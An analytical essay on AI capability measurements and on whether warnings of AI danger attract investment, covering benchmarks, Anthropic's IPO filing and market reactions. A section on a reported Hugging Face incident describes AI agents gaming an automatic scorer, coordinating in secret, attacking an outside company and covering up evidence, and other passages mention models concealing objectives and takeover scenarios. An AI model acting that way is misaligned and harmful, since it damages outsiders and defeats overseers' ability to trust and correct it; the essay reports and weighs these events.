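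The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, they have clear criteria for success, and people attempt them without knowing the project, much as a new employee would. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the quality of the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in areas beyond software, such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon, though good evidence about fixing software, is therefore weak evidence about running a hospital ward.

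### Epoch's index, and the test that OpenAI paid for

Most tests are useful only for a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index addresses this by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests they took. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

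On this scale, the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) and 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The top score rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and 24.7 in the next 21. The index supports METR's finding that progress sped up after 2024 and shows no slowdown up to September 2026. But the index can't be more reliable than the tests it combines, and companies have paid for some of those tests.

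The best-known case is FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. A month later OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10%.

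Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released model was a different version with less computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. These differences could explain the lower score. But readers in December 2024 couldn't judge the 25% score because they didn't know about the arrangement. OpenAI was still working with Epoch in 2026, on an audit of the data. The corrected set fixed errors in 42% of the problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest group.

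Open mathematical problems are better evidence, because no answer exists for a company to obtain in advance. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, and in October it released hundreds more manuscripts. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues against the scenario of superior machines but accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, which is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own word. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it, although OpenAI still chose which results to publish and used a great deal of computing power to get them.

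### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. When it released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%.

Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can use from one move to the next. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal connection, and the model carries forward only the notes it has written. OpenAI's features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

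| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning than it did at maximum reasoning effort without those features.

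OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for the company's own settings in July. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it also had a point. The people in ARC Prize's trials kept their memories between moves, and a test that removes a model's memory partly measures how well it takes notes. ARC Prize replies that a true AGI should manage under the minimal conditions, and that companies can be compared fairly only if they all use the same conditions. The 62.7% score is therefore better for comparing Astra with its rivals, though 99.9% better reflects what OpenAI's product can do.

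Many news stories mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

ARC Prize had predicted that people would continue to need fewer moves than machines, but with OpenAI's features Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks.

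### What the companies report about themselves

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide how much of it Claude had led. The company was about to offer shares based on a plan for AI that builds better AI, so it was both producing and grading the figure that investors would most want to see.

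OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's account, over half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Companies have little reason to invent such limitations, so they are more believable than the claim to have built an automated intern.

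AI can write a large share of the code and still make engineers only modestly faster. Suppose engineers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI takes over 80% of that writing without taking up any of their time. They save 24% of their week and get about 1.3 times as much done. If they spend longer checking the code, the gain is smaller.

Staff are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved so much that the 19% figure is out of date, but the misjudgement is still relevant. METR's *Why donate?* describes it as systematic. Any estimate of AI's contribution that relies on asking employees, including some that forecasters use for their timelines, may have the same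 fault.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. This gives the company's claims some outside support, but the estimate's range was wide, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the 26% figure.

### Evidence from use

If machines were already close to doing most cognitive work, we would expect businesses to be buying them quickly and producing more. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Growth is steady, but more than three-quarters of firms don't report any use. The figure also counts a firm that uses a chatbot for emails the same as one that has automated a department.

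Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

The most likely reason is that writing code was never the only obstacle. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for releasing it. Some of the extra code is probably not worth much either. The flat downloads are weaker evidence, since people don't have more time to use new software. The study gives strong reason not to treat Anthropic's 80% as a measure of output, but it can't show that the bottlenecks will last, because AI companies are now trying to automate testing and review as well.

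In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. This fits OpenAI's description of an intern, which can do the work but needs someone else to choose the direction and judge the results. Two projects are a very small sample, though, and people who have spent months on their own answer may be hard to please. The companies have also released stronger models since then.

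### From the trend to the scenario

Extending the curve is the simplest way to get from these measurements to the superior-machines scenario. In March 2026 the longest horizon was about 16 hours. Seven doublings would raise it to about 2,000 hours, a working year. That would take until mid-2028 at four months per doubling, which is close to what the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated in 2026, or until 2030 at the older rate of seven months.

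Extrapolating this way assumes that whatever drives the trend will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, suggests why it may not. Much of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Companies began by using very little computing power for this, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the total, a company can multiply that amount by ten in a year and by nearly ten again in the next. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total does. The analysis expected the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027. Growth in Epoch's index hadn't slowed by September 2026, and METR's horizon can't show whether the pace has fallen back.

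The other possibility is that AI speeds up AI research enough to replace whatever runs out. To be self-sustaining, this loop would have to keep accelerating progress even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They add both every year, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that it was not yet.

Klainerman doubts that machines will surpass people soon. He grants that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and tests the changes, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found better algorithms for training the model it runs on. But people set the goals and tests for both. He compares this to attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but nobody has assembled them into a cell that sustains itself. He also asks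 what numerical target could have led an optimising machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

Klainerman's second argument is the better one, because training needs some measure of success, and nobody has written one for a new scientific concept. His comparison with life is weaker, because claim (b) doesn't require a loop that runs without people. If AI did nine-tenths of the research and people did the rest, progress could still be very fast. Klainerman also has a stake in the question, since he is defending the future of his own profession, but that doesn't refute his arguments, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't refute Anthropic's.

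In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. The UK government provided staff for the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed drafts, but the writers had the final say. Since the contributors include some prominent sceptics, their refusal to rule out any of the three outcomes is fairly strong evidence that current data can't rule them out either.

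### Three objections to the scenario

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His best argument is that text mostly leaves out how objects behave, which children learn by seeing. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. LeCun therefore wants to build systems that learn to predict the physical world. He has left Meta to found a company that does this, so he too has a financial interest in a kind of AI.

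Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly address LeCun's objection. Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan its moves. A language-model system can therefore build a working model of a small, unfamiliar world. But a simple game is very different from a kitchen, and LeCun's objection still has force for physical work. It has less force against claim (a), which concerns cognitive work. LeCun also expects machines to reach human level eventually by another route, so he mainly disputes the method and the timing.

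Gary Marcus's strongest argument is that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others. He thinks making them larger reduces these failures without removing the cause. As of September 2026, he still disputed that Astra was AGI. Bengio and colleagues found much the same unevenness early in 2026. Leading systems answered expert science questions but struggled to count objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in long tasks.

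However, METR finds that the horizon at 80% success has grown at about the same rate as the one at 50%, so reliability is improving too, though from a lower starting point. But in many jobs, a person who failed one time in five would be dismissed, and METR has not measured the horizon at 99%, which would need many more tasks. Marcus has also argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. In a separate trial where ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a small maze-solving program for one game and added rules for combat, so Marcus could be right about the method but too pessimistic about the date.

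The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against claim (b) in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). (Prakash Narayanan, who gives a zero chance of doom, is a different person.) They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. Benchmarks measure only invention, and adoption usually takes decades. Factories, for instance, needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to rebuild them and reorganise the work. The slow rise in adoption among US firms and the gap between code and releases fit this account.

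Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But chatting to a model every week is much easier than rebuilding a company around it, so this answers only part of the argument. A stronger reply is that the loop in AI research needs adoption by only a few frontier companies, which are already eager. If it took hold there, slow adoption elsewhere might delay the effects of much better machines, but it would not prevent their rapid arrival. Whether this happens depends on how much current models speed up research, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, invites disagreement on that point.

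Narayanan and Kapoor also reject much of claim (c). They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, and they expect people to remain in control and to spend more of their working time overseeing AI. To control and oversee AI systems, people have to notice what those systems are doing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking skills with a set of tasks, some of them impossible, and had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had found a way to cheat on the tasks, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that it wouldn't catch them. According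 to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, agents also worked out how to cover up evidence, and some pressed others to fail their own tests to get information for the group.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at the company's offices. Under OpenAI's terms, they could read the agents' logs only on the premises and study only one week of a two-month episode. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks this left out the part that matters most for judging how serious the incident was, when agents gained access to OpenAI's own systems.

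The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that if the model had lied in its analysis, "we are not confident we would have detected it". Wijk said the bigger problem was that the AI analysis tended to accept the attacking agents' own reasoning too readily.

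The incident is evidence for part of claim (c). Systems that a frontier company was supposed to contain took unauthorised, harmful actions against outsiders. They coordinated on a large scale, and for a long time nobody noticed. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic's models had been involved in smaller incidents, and IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) counts three recent cases across the two companies.

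The attack on Hugging Face also weakens an earlier argument for reassurance. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but took some comfort that OpenAI was detecting this, reasoning that a company able to catch minor misconduct would probably catch worse. About two weeks later, agents running that model and others attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took another week to work out that those agents were responsible.

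However, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing the researchers found shows them seeking power or survival for its own sake. Nor did the incident show that people had lost the ability to stop them, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it understood what had happened and later paused some of its work.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, thinks the "rogue AI" account is misleading and that basic engineering precautions would have prevented the attack. In her view, talk of machines with intentions lets OpenAI escape blame and makes its products look extremely powerful. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, similarly objects to commentators who described the agents as civilisations, and says OpenAI encouraged such language, according to the university.

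Khlaaf is very likely right that OpenAI could have prevented this attack, and the company deserves the blame. But poor engineering only explains how the agents got out. It doesn't explain why hundreds of them then worked together on an attack nobody had asked for, and that needs explaining even if they had no intentions in any human sense. Blaming a security flaw is also less reassuring if the agents can look for such flaws themselves.

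Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws the most alarming conclusion. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they could then gradually gain control of the company. Each step is conceivable, but the incident is evidence only that agents have the abilities needed for the early ones. To go further, agents would have to pursue a goal that outlasts a single test, and these agents showed little sign of having one.

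Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how far the agents would have gone or how training had produced it. METR has since called for full investigations that would answer such questions, according to The Decoder, and acknowledges that an investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need the company's logs and training records, which outsiders can see only with the company's permission.

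## Does talk of dangerous, superhuman AI bring in investment?

Talk of superhuman AI almost certainly brings in investment, because investors in AI companies are paying for what they expect machines to do later. It is much less clear whether talk of danger does. In November 2026, after months of public argument about extinction, Anthropic raised more money in a share sale than any company before it. But its revenue for the first half of the year was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, and growth like that would attract investors in any industry.

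### How a warning could raise a valuation

The critics' argument usually runs like this:

1. A company, or somebody who works there, warns that its AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Listeners conclude that the AI must be extremely powerful.
3. Investors expect anything so powerful to earn enormous profits, either by replacing paid labour or because no customer can afford to be without it.
4. Investors who fear missing out bid against one another, and the company's valuation rises. It spends the money on chips and staff, builds a better model and can then give a more convincing warning.

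Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, which was mostly about critics outside the technology industry. He complained that academics and film-makers took companies' boasts at face value and merely turned the promised benefits into horrors. This brought the critics readers and grants, and gave the companies what looked like independent confirmation that their products worked.

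In the 2026 versions of this argument, the criticism comes from the companies' own staff. Serazio, a professor of communication, asks what all the capital could be paying for if not the most powerful technology in history. He counts Coxon's and Amodei's warnings as part of the sale, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour applies Vinsel's term to the same warnings in Jacobin. Clea Bourne, who studies public relations at Goldsmiths, University of London, focuses more on the emotions involved. Her paper *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism* (2024) treats AI hype as a product of the promotional industries, which can use anxiety as well as hope. Her account fits the fear of missing out better than the fear of extinction.

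The argument that talk of danger attracts investment is plausible, but it can fail in several ways. A product can be dangerous because it is unreliable, like a car with bad brakes, and that makes it less valuable. A powerful technology may also earn its makers little if several companies compete on price. And a government that believes the warnings may restrict the product or take a share of the profits.

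A rough calculation shows how much a warning's effect on a company's value depends on the government. Suppose investors give a company a 20% chance of building something worth $5 trillion, and otherwise expect it to be worth nothing. They also see a 5% chance that the government would prevent it from profiting. The company is then worth 0.20 × 0.95 × $5 trillion, or $950 billion. If a frightening warning persuades them that the chance of success is 25%, the company gains only if they put the chance of government interference below 24%, because 0.25 × 0.76 × $5 trillion is also $950 billion. A warning could therefore raise or lower the company's value, and it isn't possible to tell which from this reasoning alone.

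The chance of extinction hardly affects an investor's choice of shares. If AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares will be worthless, but so will government bonds and everything else the investor could have bought. A 10% chance of extinction reduces the expected value of every asset by the same 10%, so an investor can fully believe claim (c), loss of control or extinction, and still ignore it when choosing what to buy.

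### What the companies pay to advertise

Serazio's study of more than seventy television commercials for AI provides some evidence that danger is not the main sales pitch. He found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes promote AI as help with organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or composing a eulogy. Companies apparently prefer to sell convenience when they choose and pay for the message. But commercials are aimed at customers, and investors may respond to something else.

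The columnist Parmy Olson suggests that warnings could help in a subtler way. Her Straits Times article *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites research since the 1940s showing that people can be more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. In the classic experiment, Carl Hovland and colleagues played American soldiers one of two radio talks arguing that the war with Japan would be long. One gave only arguments for this view, and the other also mentioned arguments against it. The balanced talk worked better on men who initially disagreed, while the one-sided talk worked better on those who already agreed. If AI investors respond as the soldiers did, admitting to dangers should win over doubters but do little for enthusiasts, who would have invested anyway.

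Olson's explanation is also less cynical than the claim that warnings of extinction are advertising. An executive who admits to a risk seems honest, so listeners trust him when he talks about curing cancer.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Critics often cite two occasions when a company called a model too dangerous to release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. According to Olson, the only result was greater curiosity about what OpenAI was building.

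During those nine months OpenAI also set up its for-profit arm and secured a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. This timing doesn't prove that the warning attracted the money, since Microsoft also gained a large customer for its cloud computing business. The warning was about people misusing GPT-2, not machines escaping control, so this is at best an example of a company promoting its technology as powerful.

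The decision to withhold GPT-2 is also weak evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the danger, because GPT-2 was not a product and the company lost no sales by withholding it. A year later, OpenAI kept its successor, GPT-3, on its own servers and charged for access, partly, it said, because this made misuse easier to stop. Since this policy served both safety and profit, outsiders could not tell which motive mattered more.

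In April 2026, Anthropic made the more specific claim that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown security flaws in several operating systems. It gave access only to a small group of vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, so they could fix their software before others obtained similar tools. Olson calls the evidence "unsettling", but notes that Anthropic presented it with a slick video while preparing to sell shares. She also admits that outsiders could hardly judge the warning without access to the model.

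METR did get access, and it measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version, which shows that Anthropic had not invented the jump in ability. But METR's tasks cover software work in general, so the result is only indirect evidence that the model was too dangerous to sell. The claims about security flaws are easier to check than most claims about AI, because the software's maintainers can try to reproduce each flaw.

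The restriction probably also cost Anthropic revenue, since by 2026 it had plenty of customers who would have paid for its best model. This makes the limits on Mythos better evidence of sincerity than those on GPT-2. The evidence is not conclusive, because computing power was scarce, and a company that can't serve everybody might start with customers like Apple and Amazon anyway. Companies have also long used exclusive access to increase demand for a product.

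### AGI as a contract term

Under OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, a claim that machines had surpassed people would directly affect who got paid. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its rights covered only technology short of AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when such a system existed, and Microsoft would have no right to it.

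Under these terms, OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft could gain by denying that it had arrived. The later definition of AGI, reportedly a system that could generate $100 billion in profits, protected Microsoft because OpenAI couldn't meet it with an impressive demonstration.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner, and OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived.

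Critics can fairly cite this as a case where a vague scientific term had financial consequences. But it fits badly with the idea that talk of imminent AGI attracted the money. Under the 2019 terms, the sooner Microsoft expected AGI, the less its licence was worth. Microsoft still invested billions more, so it presumably thought AGI was some way off, or that it could renegotiate in time, as it did.

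OpenAI told its other early investors that it would be wise to treat their investment "in the spirit of a donation", and that it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. OpenAI was making a grand claim about the technology, but it was also warning investors that they might never get their money back, and it capped the profits of those who did. Some investors may still have found this exciting.

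### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 is the best document for testing the critique, because Anthropic wrote it to sell shares and can be sued for what it contains. In September, Semafor had asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would describe a possible end to civilisation as a risk factor.

Anthropic's SEC filing describes concerns about existential risk in the passive voice. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the whole sentence, which begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic thus reports that some people are worried without saying whether the company agrees with them. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in this form, and mostly treats making AI do what people intend as an ordinary engineering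 problem. Amodei has been blunter elsewhere, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

Journalists emphasised the length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing. Boston 25 News counts 93 pages out of 335 (about 28%), compared with 38 out of more than 250 (at most 15%) for SpaceX, the rocket company that owns Elon Musk's xAI. Most of Anthropic's 93 pages cover risks other than the end of humanity, including scarce computing power, reliance on a few large customers, opposition to data centres and a legal dispute with the Pentagon. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes a passage on what might happen to the business if the public came to believe that Claude was sentient.

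Companies write at such length largely because of American law, which requires them to describe the important risks of buying their shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement left out a material fact, even if they can't prove that it meant to deceive them. A company may lose billions by omitting a warning, so it has reason to include even superfluous ones, which cost very little. Hubinger had published his estimate of the chance of extinction by October, so Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have left the subject out.

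Before the filing, The State of AI, a little-known news site, pointed out that the law would also limit what Anthropic could say. It argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for the company to discuss for five years. Now its officers and directors had to sign a description of that risk. If they had thought that fear of extinction attracted investors, they could have described the danger vividly, which would also have been legally safer. They chose a cautious sentence instead, which is modest evidence against the critique.

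Some of the more technical warnings are more informative and would not appear on a lawyer's list of standard risks. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A badly behaved model could therefore undermine that work or introduce faults into later models. The company adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their behaviour. These warnings also make the product look worse rather than more powerful, at least to a customer who wants to trust it.

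In the parts of the filing meant to attract investors, Anthropic mostly emphasises how powerful AI will be. ABC News quotes the company as expecting AI to transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. These parts also include a letter in which the founders write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" and present Anthropic as a company founded largely to help the world avoid those dangers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes the filing as suggesting that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with them.

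Anthropic has something to gain from fear of AI, because a company that sells careful AI needs customers who think carelessness is dangerous. But it also needs them to believe that a good company can manage the danger. Anyone who expected a one-in-four chance of extinction might prefer that nobody, including Anthropic, built the product.

### One company lists and the other waits

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company priced its shares at $83, above its intended range of $70 to $78, giving it a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The company raised more than $107 billion in total, including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

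The timing of Anthropic's IPO looked bad. The Nasdaq index had fallen by more than 11% since early October, and American share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day of the IPO, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The day before, about 80 researchers, executives and academics had called Anthropic reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). They were especially worried about AI that builds new versions of itself, which is central to Anthropic's business plan.

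Anthropic's association with warnings of extinction clearly didn't drive investors away, but that doesn't mean it attracted them. *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (Bloomberg, 2026) puts the company's value in June at $965 billion. By the time it listed, its value had risen by about 55%, and the new investment accounted for part of that increase. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Revenue growth could therefore explain most of the rise in value without any contribution from the warnings.

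Investors were still paying a price that made sense only if Anthropic became much larger. At the third-quarter rate, $1.5 trillion is about 22 years of revenue, before any costs. A Morningstar analyst, quoted by The National, valued the shares at $92 each and named competition and the cost of building models as the main uncertainties.

After trading began, Anthropic published a message from Amodei that gave shareholders who wanted growth at all costs reason for alarm. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026), he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. The shares fell during the day, but they had opened 34% above the offer price in a falling market, so it would be wrong to blame his message for the decline.

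OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026. Sam Altman said that "given everything happening with safety", this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He later explained that investors' short-term expectations could conflict with slowing down for safety, according to Yeniçağ's Turkish-language report *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*.

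Altman gave this reason in the week when talk of extinction was loudest. If such talk reliably raised valuations, that was a strange time to put off going public. But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Ma recalls a *New York Times* report from June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that the company was already leaning towards 2027. SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then dropped sharply. Taube's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs* quotes Reena Aggarwal, a finance professor at Georgetown University, who blames volatile markets and high interest rates for the delays that autumn. Oura, which makes smart rings, also postponed its listing, although nobody considers its products a threat to humanity.

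Altman also didn't talk much like someone promoting fear of AI. He called the risk of extinction "unacceptable" but said he didn't know how anyone could arrive at an estimate such as 10%, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026).

### How investors reacted in September

Two days after Coxon resigned, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked financial analysts whether such warnings mattered. Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P answered "No" and said that whether a company might end civilisation didn't come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help, because if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves. He also said that companies want attention before a share sale.

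Singh gives the best available version of the investment argument, because he explains how AI's danger, and not only its power, could produce revenue. His reasoning applies much better to hacking than to extinction, since customers can buy protection from hackers. Other investors disagreed. Paul Kedrosky said that some feared the talk would lead the White House to take a stake in AI companies and dilute their holdings. Mark Malek, who manages investments at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike.

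Share prices fell after Amodei called on Saturday 12 September for companies to improve AI more slowly, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reports that on Monday an index of chip makers dropped 6%, Nvidia lost 3.5%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%. The Nasdaq 100 was down 1.7% in early trading.

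But Microsoft, Google and Meta each rose by more than 2% that day, according to *Рынок разошёлся* (2026), a Russian article on *The Wall Street Journal*'s coverage. Meta had been down in early trading. Daily Excelsior's *Could AI Safety Fears Slow the Progress of Wall Street’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the broader Nasdaq Composite lost only about 0.6%, and that the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained more than 15% and 12% over the following days.

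This pattern makes most sense if investors were reacting to the possibility that AI companies would slow down, rather than to the possibility of extinction. A slowdown would reduce chip makers' sales, but it might save money for Microsoft, Google and Meta, which buy those chips in enormous quantities. Extinction would be equally bad for all of them. The rise in cybersecurity shares fits Singh's idea that danger creates demand, but the gains went to companies that sell protection, and investors seem to have sold shares in many of the companies that supply AI itself.

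The timing also suggests this. Peck found analysts unconcerned two days after Coxon's warning about extinction, and the large falls came on the first trading day after Amodei proposed slowing down. But this is only one episode, and investors were already nervous about how much AI companies were borrowing. Interest rates had also risen. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares, so the share prices most relevant to the critique didn't exist.

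Economists usually try to isolate such effects with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and subtract that from its actual move on the day of the news. If Nvidia normally moves 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq 100, a 1.7% fall in the index would predict a fall of about 2.6% in Nvidia. Nvidia fell 3.5%, which would leave about 0.9 percentage points that might be due to the news. This would understate the effect, because AI companies make up so much of the index that the news probably moved the index too. A better test would compare many warnings, some about extinction and some about slowing down, and would measure private fundraising as well as share prices.

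The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against American housing before 2008, offered a different commercial explanation for the September warnings. He called them "hype and puffery" and a "cover" for slowing growth, so that companies could blame caution for disappointing sales. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, which gives him some support. But its revenue still grew 45% in those three months, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year, and few companies would feel a need to excuse that.

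### Is fear bad for business?

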